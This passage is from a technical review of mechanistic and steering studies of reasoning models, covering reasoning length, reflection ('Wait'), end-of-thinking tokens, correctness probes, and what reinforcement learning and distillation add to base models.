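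They computed a steering direction from the difference between the activation before the answer mark, $h_{\text{end}}$, and the activations before the steps, $h_k$:

$$s = \operatorname{mean}_k\,(h_{\text{end}} - h_k)$$

Adding this direction in five middle or five late layers made solutions shorter, and subtracting it made them longer. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changed by only about 1 per cent. Above about 0.8, the model kept repeating the same steps, so the extra length added no further reasoning. The direction therefore influences when the model finishes. Since $s$ compares the last position with earlier ones, it may combine several things that change during a solution, such as the step number and whether the model has already found the answer.

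### When the end-of-thinking token does not end reasoning

Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that inserting the end-of-thinking token often doesn't end a model's reasoning, so the token doesn't control stopping by itself. They tested two methods that save computing time by inserting the token early. DEER inserts it when the model is confident in a trial answer, and DynaSoR does so when several trial answers agree. They counted a failure whenever the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking token, as if it had still been reasoning. The table gives the share of responses with this failure, averaged over five benchmarks.

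| Model | DEER (%) | DynaSoR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

The highest rate was 57.5 per cent (23 of 40 problems), for QwQ-32B with DEER on a set of competition problems. Model size cannot fully explain the differences, because the two 14B models differ so much. These rates probably understate the problem, because they include responses in which the model ended its reasoning before either method intervened, and because a model can keep reasoning in its answer without writing a second token.

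When the distilled 14B model was run with DEER on MATH-500, there were no failures if the model wrote the end-of-thinking token itself. When DEER inserted the token, failures were rare if it had removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but rose to about 40 per cent if it had removed over nine-tenths. The text before the second end-of-thinking token also looks like reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens and contained "Wait" 22 times, while the text after the second token had a median length of 463 tokens and no "Wait".

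Across 168 failures, the number of tokens before the second end-of-thinking token correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens the early exit had saved. The model seems to resume the reasoning it would otherwise have done. This does not require a stored length, because a harder problem would leave more work to do with or without the early exit.

Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens attend too little to the inserted end-of-thinking token. They added a constant $\alpha$ to its attention score in every head and layer while the model wrote the answer, which multiplies its weight relative to any other token by $e^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a head that gave the token 1 per cent of its attention would give it about 36 per cent. In the distilled 14B model with DEER, failures fell from 16.3 to 3.8 per cent and answers became about half as long. Increasing attention to the token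 just before the inserted one made failures more common, so disturbing attention in general does not explain the improvement. In QwQ-32B, a smaller increase of $\alpha = 2$ reduced failures only from 33.9 to 28.0 per cent. When the researchers skipped the chain of thought entirely, this model also wrote another end-of-thinking token in 60 per cent of responses, which suggests that it learned the habit in training.

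Simpler changes to the text also reduced failures. In the distilled 14B model, inserting the end-of-thinking token twice reduced them to 4.4 per cent, and preceding the token with a phrase that announced the answer reduced them to 0.1 per cent. Forbidding the model to write a second end-of-thinking token removed the failures by definition, but the model still went on at length, now unable to mark where its reasoning ended. Answers grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens, and accuracy fell from 73.3 to 69.4 per cent.

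Making the model stop can also remove reasoning that it needs. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the inserted token had failed to stop it, the distilled 14B model originally got 91.9 per cent right. Increasing the attention eliminated most of these failures, but accuracy on the same problems fell to 79.8 per cent.

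## Signals of correctness and whether reflection corrects errors

When Koh and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, it got fewer answers right, so some of the lost reasoning was useful. Reflection would be most useful if it began when the model's activations already contained a signal of an error. In the pencil example, that signal would be present at "= 53." and would raise the probability of "Wait". Researchers have found signals of correctness in reasoning models, but a signal that a probe can read doesn't necessarily trigger reflection, and reflection doesn't necessarily fix the error.

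### Checking an answer against a target

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses CountDown, a task in which answers are simple to check. The model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on this task alone, using the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The trained model writes one attempt per line and ends each with a verdict, "(this works)" or "(not 28)", so they knew exactly where to look for the check.

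The check is narrow. In one printed attempt, the model computes 40 − 14 − 20 as 10 − 20 = −10, although 40 − 14 is 26, and then writes "(not 28)". The verdict is right, but the check only compares the written result with the target, and the arithmetic error stays in the text.

Linear probes on the activations detected whether an attempt had reached the target, usually with over 90 per cent accuracy after the first few layers. In each layer, Lee and colleagues then picked the 50 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's success vector and the 50 most similar to its failure vector, together 0.9 per cent of all neurons. In the second half of the network, many of these output vectors promote recognisable words. One promotes "correctly" and "accurately", and another promotes "failed" and "not enough" (the latter in Chinese).

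Setting the success neurons to zero lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to 0.70 (a figure caption gives 0.54), but "this" remained the most likely word. Silencing the failure neurons as well made the model reject more correct solutions. The failure neurons should be inactive after a success, but they still have an effect because the nonlinearity $\sigma$ gives inactive neurons small negative values instead of zero. A small negative multiple of a vector that favours "failed" slightly favours success, and silencing the neuron removes that effect.

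Silencing attention heads had a much larger effect. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10 per cent of their attention to the target number when the model had just written a correct result. All but one were in layer 22 or earlier of the model's 36 layers. The researchers ranked these heads by how strongly each one's weights would activate the success neurons, then silenced them one after another until the check failed. Silencing three heads in layer 17 was enough. On 300 problems that the model had solved, silencing these three at each verdict made it reject the correct solution almost every time and keep trying combinations indefinitely. The success neurons' activations mostly fell to around zero or below.

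In this model, the heads are necessary for the check, and the late neurons mainly help express its result. Other ways of ranking the heads gave different small sets that also disabled the check, so these three are not the only set that controls it. The experiment also shows how a signal of correctness can affect reasoning length, because nothing prompts a model to stop if it cannot detect that it has reached a solution.

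The result was less clear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. Lee and colleagues gave it five worked examples in the same format and had to silence 351 of its 1,920 heads to get a comparable effect. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct solution but immediately recovered with a sentence such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." They infer that it has a larger circuit for verification. However, they silenced the heads only at the verdict, so the same heads may have contributed to the recovery. Here "Wait" does correct an error, but the prompt contains the number to check against. Few problems do, and the pencil problem, for example, doesn't state that the answer should be 43.

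### Probing for a correct answer

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for signals of correctness in problems without a stated target. They split six reasoning models' chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model extract and grade the answer in each piece. They then trained a small probe to predict the grade from the last-layer activation at the end of each piece.

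They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was above 0.7 for nearly every combination of model and dataset, and above 0.9 for the distilled Qwen 32B model on AIME problems. One exception was the distilled Llama 8B model on logic puzzles, at 0.67. Many of the best probes were linear. The scores were also fairly well calibrated. To measure this, researchers sort the predictions into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers:

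$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share correct}_b - \text{average score}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The expected calibration error was at most 0.10 in 21 of 24 combinations and at most 0.14 in the other three.

The probes generalized to similar kinds of problems but not reliably to different ones. For the distilled Llama 8B model, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, about the same as one trained on GSM8K itself. A probe trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles.

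Correctness was partly predictable before the model had written an answer. In the Llama model, the probe's accuracy a tenth of the way through a piece was 14 points below its final level of 79 per cent. Some of this early signal could reflect the difficulty of the question, but Dong and colleagues have evidence that difficulty does not explain all of it. They kept only questions on which Qwen3-32B had written exactly four correct and four incorrect chains, so difficulty could not separate the two groups. When two smaller Qwen3 models read these chains, probes on them still reached AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.72 on AIME problems. However, the test sets contained only about 24 chains, and the incorrect chains may also have differed in length from the correct ones.

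The models do not seem to make full use of this information. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high enough, the models used up to 24 per cent fewer tokens without losing accuracy. The researchers had also split each chain of reasoning at the points where the model started to reconsider, and most of the answers in the pieces before the last were correct. The models therefore often reflect after a correct answer, even when their activations contain evidence that it is correct.

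### What uncertainty before reflection could mean

Yan and colleagues argue that a model reflects when it is uncertain. Part of their evidence is that entropy is higher in the steps just before reflection. To test whether the reflection direction also contains information about correctness, they projected each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the end-of-thinking token onto that direction, then trained a classifier on the projections to predict whether the final answer was right. For the distilled Qwen 14B model, the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.72 for a classifier that used the final layer's whole vector. The corresponding figures were 0.77 and 0.74, respectively, for the distilled Llama 8B model, and 0.56 for both classifiers on QwQ-32B, little better than guessing.

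The comparison is biased towards the reflection direction, because its classifier used every layer while the other used only the last. Projections onto random directions in every layer would have been a fairer baseline. The measurement also comes at the end-of-thinking token, when all the reflection is over, and hard questions tend to produce both more reflection and more wrong answers, so the result cannot show what started the reflection.

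Entropy can also be high for a reason unrelated to correctness. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, separated reflections that merely affirm what the model has already written from other reflections. The judge they used to classify reflections was right about 81 per cent of the time on a hand-labelled sample. In a distilled 1.5B model, the affirming reflections tended to begin with a less probable word. When the researchers had the model continue several times from the same point, it sometimes reflected and sometimes went on with the solution, so it was uncertain about what to write next even though the preceding step was usually correct. Yan and colleagues average entropy over all the tokens of a step, so their measure could include both this kind of uncertainty and doubt about a result.

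### Steering reflection down and up

Steering gives more direct evidence of how reflection affects accuracy. Yan and colleagues added the reflection direction, scaled by $\lambda$, only at the first token of each paragraph-sized step, in all but the first six and last six layers. In the Llama model, steering at every token damaged accuracy at much lower strengths. The table gives the change in reasoning tokens, then the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

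| Model | GSM8K, $\lambda = -0.96$ | GSM8K, $\lambda = 0.48$ | MATH-500, $\lambda = -0.96$ | MATH-500, $\lambda = 0.48$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B | −49%; −1.8 | +124%; +0.2 | −32%; −3.8 | +50%; +0.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | −43%; −0.1 | +185%; −0.3 | −32%; −2.2 | +75%; +0.4 |
| QwQ-32B | −32%; −0.1 | +52%; −0.1 | −21%; −0.3 | +33%; 0.0 |

Extra reflection corrected very little. On GSM8K, the Llama model used more than twice as many tokens, but its accuracy rose only from 90.09 to 90.25 per cent, a net correction of under 2 per cent of its errors. Reducing reflection did more harm to that model, particularly outside mathematics, where its accuracy fell 7.7 points on a set of computer science questions. The two larger models stayed within about a point of their original accuracy on the same kind of test.

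Some of these losses may not be due to reduced reflection, because the steering also removes other reasoning. On GSM8K, it cut the tokens in steps with reflection keywords by 85 per cent in the distilled 1.5B model and 76 per cent in the 7B model. It cut the tokens in other steps by 44 and 34 per cent, respectively. Nearly half of the tokens saved came from these other steps, although the keywords may have missed some reflection there.

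Yan and colleagues also sorted the MATH-500 problems by how often the Llama model solved them without steering. Reducing reflection lowered accuracy from 98.0 to 94.8 per cent on the easy problems and from 60.0 to 53.2 on the medium ones, but only from 12.5 to 12.3 on the hard ones. They suggest that reflection doesn't help much on hard problems. But if they sorted the problems with the same runs that supplied the unsteered scores, the hard group would include some on which the model had been unlucky. Accuracy on that group would tend to rise in new runs, which could hide a real loss from steering.

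### Neurons that separate correct from failed reasoning

Dong and colleagues tried to improve correctness itself. Their method, AdaRAS, steers the 50 highest-ranked neurons from their comparison of correct and incorrect chains. At each token, it shifts every selected neuron towards its value in correct reasoning:

$$m_i \leftarrow m_i + \alpha\,(\bar m_i^{\text{correct}} - \bar m_i^{\text{incorrect}})$$

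It does this only when a separate classifier predicts from the activations on the prompt that the model will fail. Without this classifier, Qwen3-1.7B solved one fewer problem on the 2024 AIME and two fewer on the 2025 AIME.

The 13.6-point gain on the 2025 AIME is three more problems solved out of 22, the same number as on the 2024 test. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 47.3 to 52.7 per cent, and on MATH-500 from 84.8 to 86.4. In these tests the model always output the most likely token, so a small change early on could alter all the reasoning that followed. With a 4B model and the usual token sampling, the gain was only about 1 point on each year's AIME, less than the variation between runs.

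Steering these neurons made responses 1 to 8 per cent shorter on all four mathematics sets for which Dong and colleagues report length. They did not count reflection markers, but their printed excerpts suggest that steering improved the derivations rather than making the model recheck its work more. In one excerpt, the unsteered model evaluates a product of logarithms as 1/3, while the steered model gets the correct value, 3, without first writing the wrong one.

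The table compares the three kinds of late-layer neuron.

| Study | What the neurons separate | Where they are | Effect of changing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Long, reflective, correct responses from short, unreflective, wrong ones | Over half in the last layer | Little change in length or reflection; accuracy rises in some tests after an inserted "wait" |
| Lee and colleagues | Attempts that reach a target from those that miss it | 50 of each kind per layer; readable ones mostly in the second half | A less certain verdict |
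| Dong and colleagues | Correct from incorrect chains | Mostly middle to late layers | Somewhat higher accuracy at about the same length |

None of these studies measured how much the sets overlap. The contrast Zhao and colleagues used to identify long-reasoning neurons included correctness, so some of those neurons may be correctness neurons instead. That would explain why amplifying them affected accuracy more than length.

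### How often a second look changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked the answers that models propose before their final one. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94 per cent of a sample of its marks. The researchers counted the text between consecutive candidate answers as a reflection.

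More than 90 per cent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is. A chain that corrects its answer once and then confirms it nine times counts as 10 per cent corrective, and a chain that starts with the right answer has nothing to correct. Suppose a share $a$ of first answers is right, reflection corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. The final accuracy is

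$$A = a + (1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 84.7 per cent with full reasoning and 80.9 per cent when a small detector stopped the reasoning at the first candidate answer. If reflection never spoiled a right answer, it corrected $3.8/19.1$, or about a fifth, of the wrong ones. On MATH-500, stopping at the first answer more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6 to 5.6 per cent. Some of this loss may be due to mistakes by the detector, but reflection can evidently improve accuracy even if it mostly confirms the first answer.

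Kang and colleagues' definition of reflection also leaves out any checking before the first candidate answer. They found fewer reflections on hard problems, where the first answer comes later. Yan and colleagues, who count reflection keywords anywhere in the chain, found more reflection on hard GSM8K questions than on easy ones (37.5 against 25.8 per cent of steps). The different definitions may explain why the results differ, if much of the checking on hard problems happens before the model has an answer.

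Training on reflective text helps, but mostly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on reasoning chains cut at the first through sixth candidate answers, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. First answers may improve because the longer chains show several ways to solve the same problem.

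Training on examples of successful correction also did not teach the models to correct themselves. The researchers varied the share of training chains in which a wrong answer becomes right from 0 to 100 per cent. The fine-tuned Llama model followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0 per cent of the time when none of the training chains contained such a correction, and 5.3 per cent when all of them did. For the Qwen model, the figures were 4.1 and 3.6 per cent.

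### Banning the words

If most reflection only confirms an answer, a model may not need the words that introduce reflection. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) lowered the logits of these words so far that the model almost never chose them. Their method, NoWait, bans "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "maybe", "again" and "now", so it restricts much more than reflection. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after the ban, then the change in length.

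| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5; −30% | 73.3 → 71.3; −16% | 66.7 → 68.0; −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0; −29% | 70.0 → 69.3; −26% | 59.3 → 62.7; −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7; −13% | 81.3 → 83.3; −16% | 66.7 → 64.4; −14% |

Each AIME has 30 problems, so most of these differences amount to less than one problem. Some of the gains may come from length alone, because Wang and colleagues marked a response wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens before the reasoning ended.

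Banning the markers did not stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discards a false root and substitutes its solution back into both equations without using any of the banned words. Without the ban, its response derives essentially the same algebra five times. The ban can therefore remove repetition while leaving a useful check in place, so the stable accuracy is weak evidence that checking is unnecessary.

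Three distilled Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, fared worse, losing over 12 points on the 2025 AIME. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, since Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, was hardly affected. But Qwen3-32B is also the largest of the four, so size may explain part of the difference. In Yan and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, which used only distilled models, reducing reflection lowered accuracy by 1.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 0.1 at 14 billion.

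Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, later applied the ban to Qwen3 models on five benchmarks and found a small but consistent loss of accuracy. Average accuracy fell by 2.8 points in the 8B model, 1.2 in the 14B and 1.4 in the 32B, while responses became 20 to 26 per cent shorter. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and rose in none. The 8B model had the largest losses, 4.5 points on GPQA and 4.0 on olympiad problems.

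More selective methods lose less accuracy than the ban. When a reflection word appears, Xiang and colleagues ask the model to rate whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, and end the chain if it gives the maximum score. This saved 29 to 35 per cent of tokens, more than the ban did, and changed average accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.4 points. Liu and colleagues block "wait" only where its probability is low, because affirming reflections tend to begin there. This shortened the output of five models by 8 to 19 per cent at nearly the same accuracy.

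### Control over reflection and control over errors

On this evidence, steering and word bans change how often a model reflects, and so how many chances it gets to correct itself, but not how well it uses those chances. That depends on $c$, the share of wrong answers it corrects, and $h$, the share of right answers it spoils, and no method here has clearly improved either.

Extra reflection corrects few of the errors that remain after ordinary reflection. Qwen3-8B's ordinary reflection corrected up to a fifth of its wrong first answers, but steering the distilled Llama model to reason for 50 per cent longer on MATH-500 removed only about 7 per cent of its remaining errors. The comparison is rough because the models and problem sets differ. Extra reflection probably corrects less because the model cannot detect most of the remaining errors, even when it writes "Wait" more often.

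The three heads in the CountDown model come closer to controlling error detection, since silencing them changes the model's verdict on whether its result is correct. But they work by comparing the result with a number in the prompt, and nobody has yet found an equally small set of heads in a general reasoning model that detects an error such as 53 in place of 43.

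## What training adds to a base model

Reasoning training could give a base model new controls for length and reflection, or teach it to use controls it already developed in pre-training. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual view as the second, that base models already have these abilities and reinforcement learning teaches them when to activate them. Several groups have tested this by comparing reasoning models with base and instruction-tuned versions.

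### One neuron in three models

Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by how much more they activate on long responses than on short ones. The top-ranked neuron's activation jumps at mostly the same positions and to similar values in the general base model and the distilled model, but stays near zero in the instruction-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on many short instructions has biased such neurons towards inactivity, which may make long reasoning harder to learn afterwards.

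The published curves show one neuron on one randomly chosen problem, although Zhao and colleagues saw a similar tendency in a few others. The positions match in the base and distilled models, so both almost certainly processed the same text. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether the instruction-tuned model read that text too. If it wrote its own short answer, without a "wait", the neuron may have had little to respond to.

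The match suggests that the neuron's response to "wait" doesn't depend on reasoning training. But a base model that rarely reflects has the neuron too, so the neuron alone can't make a model reflect. The distilled model also had consistently more neurons above the selection threshold than either base model. Training may have recruited new neurons or slightly strengthened some that were just below the threshold.

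Even if instruction tuning silences such neurons, a model can still learn to reflect, as Luo and colleagues' instruction-tuned Qwen models did.

### Reflection before reasoning training

Some reflection appears during pre-training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested whether partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2 could still solve a task after being given reasoning that led to a wrong answer. It reports that the models showed reflection consistently throughout pre-training.

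Zhu, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a base model reflects unprompted in *From Emergence to Control*. Qwen2.5-1.5B did so in three of its 500 responses to MATH-500 (0.6 per cent). The example they print counts as reflection because one of its numbered steps begins with "Reconsider". Its final answer is 2, but the correct answer is 504.

A weak model might rarely reflect because it rarely writes reasoning that needs reflection. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had a distilled 1.5B model solve the problems, cut its text just before "wait", and let the base model continue. The base model now reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost 100 per cent for the distilled model.

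They conclude that the base model has a latent capacity for reflection. But a base model imitates the text it is given, and this text is in the conversational style of DeepSeek-R1, where "wait" is common. A useful control would cut the same traces at the ends of sentences after which the distilled model did not reflect. If the base model still reflected 18 per cent of the time, it would be responding to the style rather than the reasoning. Training adds a good deal either way, because the base model did not reflect in four out of five cases where the distilled model did after the same text.

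Some of the difference may also come from mathematical pre-training, because the distilled model's parent is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the general Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### The self-reflection vector

Zhu and colleagues then looked for a direction that separates reflective from non-reflective positions. They compared activations at the last token before "wait", often a full stop, with activations at the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. For the base model, they used the injected traces. In two-dimensional plots for both models, the two groups overlap in early layers and separate in later ones. The self-reflection vector $v$ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations in a given layer.

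Matching the tokens is a strength of this design, since a full stop is compared with a full stop. The steering formula is unusual:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot v)\,v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h' \cdot v = \big(1 + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2\big)\,(h \cdot v)$$

The intervention scales the activation $h$'s existing component along the vector $v$, instead of adding a fixed amount. If $v$ has length 10, then $\alpha = 0.03$ multiplies that component by 4. Scaling keeps the component's sign, so a positive $\alpha$ makes a negative component more negative and doesn't push every token towards reflection.

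In the distilled 1.5B model, steering worked best in the middle layers, especially layer 14 of 28. Steering early layers gave only marginal gains, and steering late layers often reduced accuracy. For base models, moderate steering across several layers worked better than steering a single layer. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, then average length in tokens.

| Model | No steering | Component strengthened | Component weakened |
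|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 84.1%; 4,755 | 87.4%; 9,458 | 83.2%; 3,716 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 92.7%; 3,585 | 93.5%; 8,959 | 91.2%; 2,439 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | 27.5%; 1,515 | 36.9%; 1,836 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 44.8%; 1,294 | 56.8%; 2,671 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0%; 1,613 | 57.7%; 2,887 | – |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as control over reflection in both directions, in pre-trained and fine-tuned models. However, they report accuracy and response length, not how often the steered models reflected, and they give no results for weakening reflection in the base models. The evidence for control in both directions is therefore limited to the length of the distilled models' responses.

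The large accuracy gains from steering the base models may have little to do with reflection. Zhao and colleagues measured 69.2 per cent for the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B base model on the same benchmark, well above the 56.8 per cent that Zhu and colleagues reached with steering. Base models' scores are sensitive to the prompt and to how the grader extracts answers, so steering may have helped the model finish with an answer the grader could extract. On GPQA, the unsteered 7B base model scored 16.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and steering lowered this to 14.8.

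Extra length alone doesn't explain the gains. Appending "wait" to the 7B base model's responses lengthened them to 3,986 tokens but raised its MATH-500 score only to 46.0 per cent. Steering with random vectors would show whether the gains depend on this particular direction.

The vector transfers between subjects. When Zhu and colleagues computed it from GPQA's science questions and used it on MATH-500, the strengthened distilled models scored 86.4 and 93.0 per cent, within about a point of their scores with the vector computed from mathematics questions.

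### Long reasoning in instruction-tuned models

In *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar direction for long reasoning as a whole. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models problems followed by either long or ordinary chains of thought, and recorded the activation at the last token. Activations for the two kinds of chain formed separate clusters, most clearly in the middle layers, and the difference between them was similar in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

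They conclude that language models encode long reasoning as a general capability, but the clusters show only that a model can distinguish one kind of text from another when reading it. A model could represent the difference between a sonnet and a limerick without being able to write either well.

Their steering experiment is a better test. They added the average difference to the first token's activation in a middle layer, then rescaled the result to the activation's original magnitude. Attention can carry the change to later tokens. They also retrieved activations from ordinary solutions to eight similar problems and added their average at the last token. With both additions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer solutions and its score on MATH-500 rose from 72.8 to 76.2 per cent. Adding only the average difference raised the score to 74.2 per cent, a gain of seven problems out of 500, and gained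 three questions out of 198 on GPQA. These differences are small enough to be chance, so most of the evidence for a general capability comes from the clusters.

### A direction that works only after training

Ward and colleagues ran the distilled Llama 8B model and its base model on the same reasoning traces, which the distilled model had generated. They computed a layer-10 backtracking direction in each model, then steered both models with each direction.

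Steering the distilled model with the base model's direction made it backtrack about as much as steering it with its own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any tested strength. Adding the mean activation, amplifying the existing activation, or steering with directions for deduction or for setting up a problem had much less effect on the distilled model.

This asymmetry is the basis for the claim that training repurposes existing representations. In the pencil example, the base model's activations might encode that "60 − 17 = 53" is an odd step, or only that a calculation has just ended. In either case the base model continues its solution, but the distilled model has been trained to write "Wait" in response to the same signal.

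The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign of a shared representation. Some similarity is expected, because the distilled model began with the base model's weights and both models processed the same text. Comparing the two models' deduction directions in the same way would show whether 0.74 is high or low for this pair.

The base model's failure to backtrack also has two possible explanations. Let $c$ be the activation's position along the direction, and let $r$ be the score of "Wait" minus the score of the most likely alternative:

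$$r = b + k\,c$$

Here $k$ is how strongly later layers respond to the direction, and $b$ is the model's general tendency to write "Wait". The table gives invented values for two base models and a reasoning model, with $c$ starting at zero.

| | Base model, no connection | Base model, low tendency | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response $k$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score before steering | −12 | −12 | −3 |
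| Score after raising $c$ by 4 | −12 | −8 | 1 |
| Probability of "Wait" after steering | 0.0006% | 0.03% | 73% |

Neither base model would ever seem to backtrack, but training has to connect the signal to the word "Wait" in one, while in the other the connection already exists and training only has to make the word more likely. Counting words in the output, as Ward and colleagues did, can't distinguish the two models, but measuring the change in the score of "Wait" could.

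The result from injected traces favours a low tendency, at least in Qwen. If text in R1's style is enough to make a base model write "wait" 18.6 per cent of the time, $b$ must depend heavily on the preceding text. Steering Ward and colleagues' base model while it continues a reasoning trace, instead of answering in its own style, would test this.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Whether training reuses what a base model already has may depend on the kind of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models by adding a few steering vectors to their base models.

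They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that steers the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. The two models then run side by side. The base model writes the text, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the autoencoder picks a category and the matching vector steers the base model. The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that this hybrid closes:

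$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{hybrid}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{reasoning}} - \text{acc}_{\text{base}}}$$

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The reported figure for distillation is 11 per cent, but the four distilled models average 8.5 per cent. Including QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, raises the average to 11 per cent. Three of the reasoning models share the base Qwen2.5-32B, so they give the fairest comparison. Each cell gives the accuracy of the base, hybrid and reasoning models, then the share of the gap closed.

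| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5, 95.5, 97.2; 94% | 61.1, 81.8, 95.8; 60% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Distillation | 69.4, 78.4, 97.6; 32% | 61.0, 66.4, 97.5; 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7, 77.9, 97.9; 29% | 60.9, 66.3, 98.3; 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation installs new ones. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, their full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap. As controls, they chose the category at random, which reduced this to 20 to 28 per cent, and replaced the vectors with random ones, which made the hybrids worse than the base models.

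But differences in reasoning may not explain the whole gap. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the 32B base model scored lower than the 7B one, which got 71.5 per cent. The larger model probably lost marks by failing to finish or to present its answer properly, and a few steering vectors might fix that without changing how it reasons.

Distilled models also write less like their base models. The hybrids steered 12 to 24 per cent of tokens for distilled models and 5 to 12 per cent for models trained by reinforcement learning. Imitating R1's style takes more changes, and a handful of vectors may not be able to make them all, even if the underlying mechanisms are the same. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could reflect a limit of their vectors. They measured accuracy, so the results don't directly show whether the hybrids reflected more or reasoned for longer.

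This distinction makes sense because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model itself writes, while distillation can directly teach a behaviour the model never produces. If a base model reflects in 0.6 per cent of responses and training samples 16 responses per question, about one question in 11 will have a reflective response to reward. *Select and Improve* (2026) shows this limit of reinforcement learning in a controlled setting. Small models first learned to solve modular arithmetic problems by reasoning forward, backward or both ways. Reinforcement learning then improved the strategies they already knew, but models that knew only one made essentially no progress on problems suited to the other.

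Theory suggests that the content of the examples matters too. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows, in a mathematical model of search, that training on expert solutions doesn't teach efficient backtracking, because those solutions contain no dead ends. In this setting, a model trained with reinforcement learning explores dead ends and learns to back out of them, and distilling its traces into another model passes on the skill. R1's traces also come from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

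### New heads or a new ranking

Studies of attention heads also find larger changes from imitation than from reinforcement learning. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) used a form of integrated gradients to find the most important circuit, or set of connected components, in a model before and after training. About two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuit remained after distillation, and many others joined. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also added heads steadily, about half of them in the first 100 steps. Reinforcement learning added few heads, and these came and went as the reward fluctuated.

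A head that joins the circuit isn't necessarily new, because the method keeps only the highest-scoring connections and a small increase in score can move a head past the cut-off. The contrast is also between the opening of a reasoning model's response, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the opening of a base model's response, so some of the heads may serve only to produce that style.

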